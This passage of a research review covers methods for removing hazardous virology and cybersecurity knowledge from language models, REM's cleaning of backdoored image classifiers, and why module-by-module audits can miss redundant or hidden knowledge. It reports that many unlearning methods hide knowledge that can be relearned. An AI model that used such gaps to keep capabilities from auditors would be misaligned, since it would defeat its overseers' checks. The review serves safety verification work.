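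Jin and colleagues attribute the better result in the main test to the router, which keeps sending text related to the hazardous subject to the copies, so whatever the model learns from that text is removed with them. Another possibility is that a model with its copies in place already handles biology well, so training does little to repair the experts that RMU disrupted. This would help explain the result for Intern-S2, where the cleaned model scored only 61.9% in biology even with the copies restored. That left much for training to repair, and the excised version's score rose by 25 points. The cybersecurity results do not follow this pattern, so it is at best part of the explanation.

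A second report from the same laboratory, *Safin-1.5* (2026), repeats the comparison on a fourth model, Safin-1, using one set of 16 copies per layer for both subjects. In biology, the model kept 90% of the removal when the developers trained it with the copies, 40% when they trained the excised model directly, and 3% when they used RMU alone. The figures for cybersecurity were 90%, 57% and 44%. The large gap between training with the copies and training the excised model directly therefore occurs in more than one model.

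*Safin-1.5* then gave the complete model a round of safety training against attacks and removed the copies again. The biology score was 43.7%, compared with 40.8% before that round. For a company that controls every update, this is useful evidence that the separation can last through more than one kind of training, but it doesn't apply to a model whose weights are already public.

### Redirecting corrupted data in image classifiers

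*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) also adds new capacity to a finished network and later discards it. The networks classify images, and the material to be removed is mislabelled training data. In one case, an attacker has added a small pattern to some images and labelled them all as the same class. The developer has identified between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images, depending on the experiment.

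REM first adds units with random weights. It then unlearns the known corrupted images from the original units, which also harms the network's general accuracy. To repair this, REM retrains on all the data, including corrupted images that nobody has identified. Each image passes through all the original units and a random fifth of the new ones, but the known corrupted images all share the same fifth. This shared path learns the corruption strongly, while REM keeps unlearning it from the original units. After training, the developer discards the new units.

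The unlearning has to come first because a trained network will otherwise keep using the units that already contain the information, as Schoepf and colleagues explain. REX scales down the experts it copies for a similar reason.

In a test with the attacker's pattern, where the developer knew half of the corrupted images, the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of corrupted images. After five rounds, the original units alone did so for about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The researchers also multiplied accuracy on the corrupted images (judged by their true labels) by accuracy on clean ones. Averaged over three kinds of corruption and ten levels of knowledge, this score was 73.4% for REM and 48.5% for retraining from scratch without the known corrupted images. Retraining scored lower because the network learned the corruption again from the corrupted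 images that remained in the data.

Despite the method's name, redirection to the new units added fewer than four points on average, since a version that only unlearned and repaired the original units scored 69.8%. Schoepf and colleagues did not apply REM to language models or run a relearning test.

REM addresses a problem that REX does not. A large set of educational web pages almost certainly includes some virology, but REX treats every page as general text. During relocation, REX keeps general text out of the copies, so any unlabelled virology can train only the original experts, which the developer will release. In REM, an unidentified corrupted image also passes through some of the new units, so they can absorb part of the corruption, much as SGTM's reserved weights absorb unlabelled text. Letting the copies process general text that resembles the hazardous material might make REX's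 removal more complete, but the model would probably also lose more ordinary biology.

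## What a module-by-module audit can establish

A developer who has deleted some experts, as Jin and colleagues did, will want to tell customers or a regulator that the capability is gone. An outside auditor could go through the model's experts one at a time, reading a description of each, switching it off and measuring what changes. Such an audit can find a part that a capability depends on, but it cannot show that no such part exists, because parts can replace one another and can do together what none does alone.

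### Parts that can replace each other

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. Removing only one rock doesn't stop the bottle from breaking, so a test that removes one at a time identifies neither as a cause. Similarly, if two experts store the same facts about viruses, an auditor who switches off one at a time may see no effect and conclude that neither stores them.

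Partial redundancy makes parts look less important than they are. Suppose the probability that a model answers correctly is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and two experts each add 4 to a score $s$ that would otherwise be −2:

| Active experts | Score $s$ | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 99.8% |
| Either one alone | 2 | 88.1% |
| Neither | −2 | 11.9% |

Deleting one expert causes a drop of about 12 percentage points, while deleting both causes a drop of 88. An auditor who recorded the score itself would see it fall by 4 with each deletion and know that both experts matter. Mueller thinks the effects of a neural network's parts usually add up in this way, which makes each part discoverable. As of 2024, nobody had shown that a large language model contains parts that are fully redundant while all of them are active.

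Researchers have found backup components, which take over only when another component fails. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar mechanism built in, since the router replaces an excluded expert with the next-highest-scoring one. An auditor can look for backups by deleting the first component found and repeating the search without it.

### How many tests an audit needs

A model with 32 layers of 128 experts has 4,096 experts, so testing each one takes 4,096 ablations. The number of pairs is

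$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 4{,}095}{2} = 8{,}386{,}560,$$

and there are about 11.4 billion groups of three. At one minute per test, a single machine would finish the individual experts in under three days and the pairs in about 16 years. More machines would make the pairs feasible, but not larger groups. There are about $9 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose 16 of 128 expert numbers, as Salomone and colleagues did for each family in Command A+.

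Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise: delete the part with the largest effect, then look for the next one in the damaged model. Finding a group of ten this way takes about 41,000 tests. But the search needs a first deletion that has some effect, and deleting just one of two fully redundant experts has none. Mueller therefore also recommends the reverse test, which forces a part to be active where it normally is not and checks whether the behaviour appears. This could reveal either of two redundant experts, because each can produce the behaviour by itself.

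### Parts that matter only in combination

Ablation can detect a capability that needs two parts together, because deleting either one breaks it. An auditor who relies on descriptions of each part is more likely to miss it. For example, one expert might supply facts about how viruses bind to cells, and another might put laboratory steps in order. An auditor reading their descriptions would reasonably call both harmless. Deleting either would also damage legitimate work.

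Tracing the connections between parts also cannot show whether the answer depends on a particular part. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, expert A may influence expert B, and B may influence the answer, without the answer depending on A. To test whether it does, the auditor has to delete A and see whether the answer changes.

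### Testing the labels of very small experts

Reliable descriptions would at least tell an auditor which combinations to test first. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tried to get them by making experts as simple as possible. Their models have eight layers of 1,024 experts, and each expert computes

$$E(h) = u\,\varphi(d \cdot h),$$

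where $h$ is the hidden state, $d$ is the one direction the expert reads, $u$ is the one direction it writes and $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function. Comparing $u$ with the model's vocabulary shows which words the expert makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes the names of European capitals.

About 15% of the experts had a single clear category, and 65% were moderately mixed. A single direction can promote several unrelated words, even though Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts "monosemantic by construction".

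They then tested four labels by preventing the router from choosing the labelled expert on relevant prompts:

| Label | Change in the probability of the category's words | Same test with a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Geography | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Connectives such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

The labels for time and geography predicted a real effect. The other two labels failed because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. A label can therefore correctly describe what an expert writes without showing that the model relies on that expert. Numbers, for example, were spread over five clusters of experts.

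The random control is weak because a token uses at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts, so a random expert is usually idle and blocking it changes nothing. Blocking a different expert that was active on the same prompts would have been a fairer comparison. The models were also small, with at most 84 million parameters. When Ternovtsii and Bilak nudged the router towards experts for military and legal words, the effects were much smaller than for time words, and they suspect that safety-relevant content is spread over more experts.

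### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the connections instead (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that could still do the task while every other unit was held at its average activity.

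These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. Deleting a circuit from the intact network severely impaired performance on the task, so its parts were necessary as well as sufficient. This is stronger evidence than most pruning studies offer. The researchers also found that one circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the whole text. They predicted that long lists would cause errors, which happened even in the complete model.

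A small circuit is not necessarily separate from the rest of the network. The main components for closing quotation marks have 41 connections, but this task uses only nine of them, and some of the circuit's parts respond to other things in ordinary code. The method also takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model to mirror an existing ordinary one.

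Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether even single weights in these models have a describable role. They deleted a weight, collected the passages where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

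$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is the original prediction error, $L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the error without the weight and $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the error after the partial restoration. If deletion raises the error by 0.010 and the partial restoration leaves a rise of 0.002, recovery is 0.8. A good rule needs a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25. The rule also may not apply to more than half of the text.

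The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps. In the ordinary model, only about one in thirty apparent successes survived the strictest check, so an auditor who tries many descriptions and keeps the best can easily find one that looks convincing.

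### Choosing other parts for ordinary models

Ordinary models may need parts other than single weights or units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention three methods from 2025, called APD, SPD and L3D, that decompose a network's parameters into learned components. Each component might perform a recognisable function even when no single weight does. Their concern is that the result may reflect the objective of the decomposition and not what the model computes. A matrix with two rows is enough to show why this can happen:

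$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One decomposition has a component for each unit, and the other has a component for each of the diagonal directions $u$ and $v$ from the earlier example of rotated functions. Both add up exactly to the original weights, so an auditor cannot choose between them from the weights alone. If every input lies along one diagonal or the other, the diagonal decomposition needs only one component per input, which is a reason to prefer it. The auditor would still have to delete a component and see what the model could no longer do.

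Some researchers now think that ordinary units are readable enough. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activity) have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) then found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of units predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would be strongly active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, and distinguishing hazardous from ordinary virology would be much harder.

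*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured 23 open models. Within the four families of ordinary models it tested, larger models needed more units for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an auditor has more to inspect as models grow.

Knowledge can be hard to remove even when the units that hold it are readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Mixed selectivity was therefore rarely the obstacle to removing a fact, but the knowledge was still spread across units, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them.

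Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have been hard to get, and inspecting internal activity has become more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Auditors are therefore unlikely to get a full inventory of a frontier model's parts soon.

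### Reading what finetuning added

Comparing a whole model with an earlier version can reveal what a developer has recently taught it, without cataloguing its modules. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters after narrow finetuning (further training on a single subject or behaviour). They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in a middle layer's activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words. Adding a difference to the finetuned model's activity made the model write text resembling its finetuning data.

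An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both versions. It identified the broad aim of the finetuning in 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation differences identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces largely disappeared when the finetuning data included other material. When the data was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent could, on average, do more than name the broad subject. General training for chat left few traces or none. A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but a model without one may still have been narrowly trained. The method also needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, so it cannot find virology learned during pretraining. It might reveal that someone had retrained a cleaned model on virology papers, provided they had not mixed in other text.

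### Evidence for a claim of removal

A claim that one particular deletion removed virology is easier to check than a claim that no part of a model holds it. The auditor can test the finished model without searching through millions of pairs, and if a second expert holds the same facts, the model may simply answer the questions. A convincing claim needs five kinds of evidence, because each catches a different mistake:

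| Evidence | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| A random control of equal size | Taking general damage for the loss of one skill |
| Independent data | Taking a lucky choice of parts for a real effect |
| Several metrics | Taking a change in form or confidence for a loss of ability |
| Tests on related skills | Overlooking damage to useful neighbours, or hazardous skills that remain |
| A relearning test against a filtered model | Taking hidden knowledge for absent knowledge |

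Even if a chosen set of experts is no different from random ones, removing it will do more damage than removing any of 19 random sets one time in 20. An auditor who tries 100 candidate sets and wants to keep the overall risk of such a false alarm at 5% needs to compare each with 1,999 random sets. The random experts should also process about as much of the relevant text as the chosen ones, or the control may be as easy to pass as Ternovtsii and Bilak's. Minder and colleagues avoided a similar problem. A random direction may have little effect on later layers whatever the model has learned, so they used differences between pairs of states that the model had produced.

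Independent data are essential after a large search. If an auditor tests 4,096 irrelevant experts and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive for each, about 205 will look important by chance. Repeating the test on new text will eliminate most of them. The new text should preferably come from a different source, because the Spanish experts in Command A+ looked selective on one collection of passages but not on Wikipedia.

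An auditor who uses several metrics can tell whether a model has lost knowledge or only its usual way of expressing it. For the code experts in Command A+, prediction error and the number of solved problems led to different conclusions. Accuracy can also miss a real effect, as it mostly did for the two experts that each added 4 to the score. A reasonable minimum is to measure multiple-choice answers, written answers and the probability of the correct answer.

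The audit should test related skills that ought to survive the deletion, such as vaccine design and immunology, and score each one separately. It should also test skills that ought to disappear with the target, such as answering the same hazardous questions in another language or with an abstract supplied in the prompt. A deletion that passes only on the original English questions may have removed only one route to the knowledge.

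The relearning test is the hardest to replace. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models that developers had tried to make forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The test uses a filtered model as the baseline for relearning speed. SGTM passed this comparison in a small model, but repeating it for a frontier model would require paying for a second pretraining run. Deeb and Roger's test, which checks whether retraining on some facts brings back others, needs no second model but covers only the facts the auditor thought to include.
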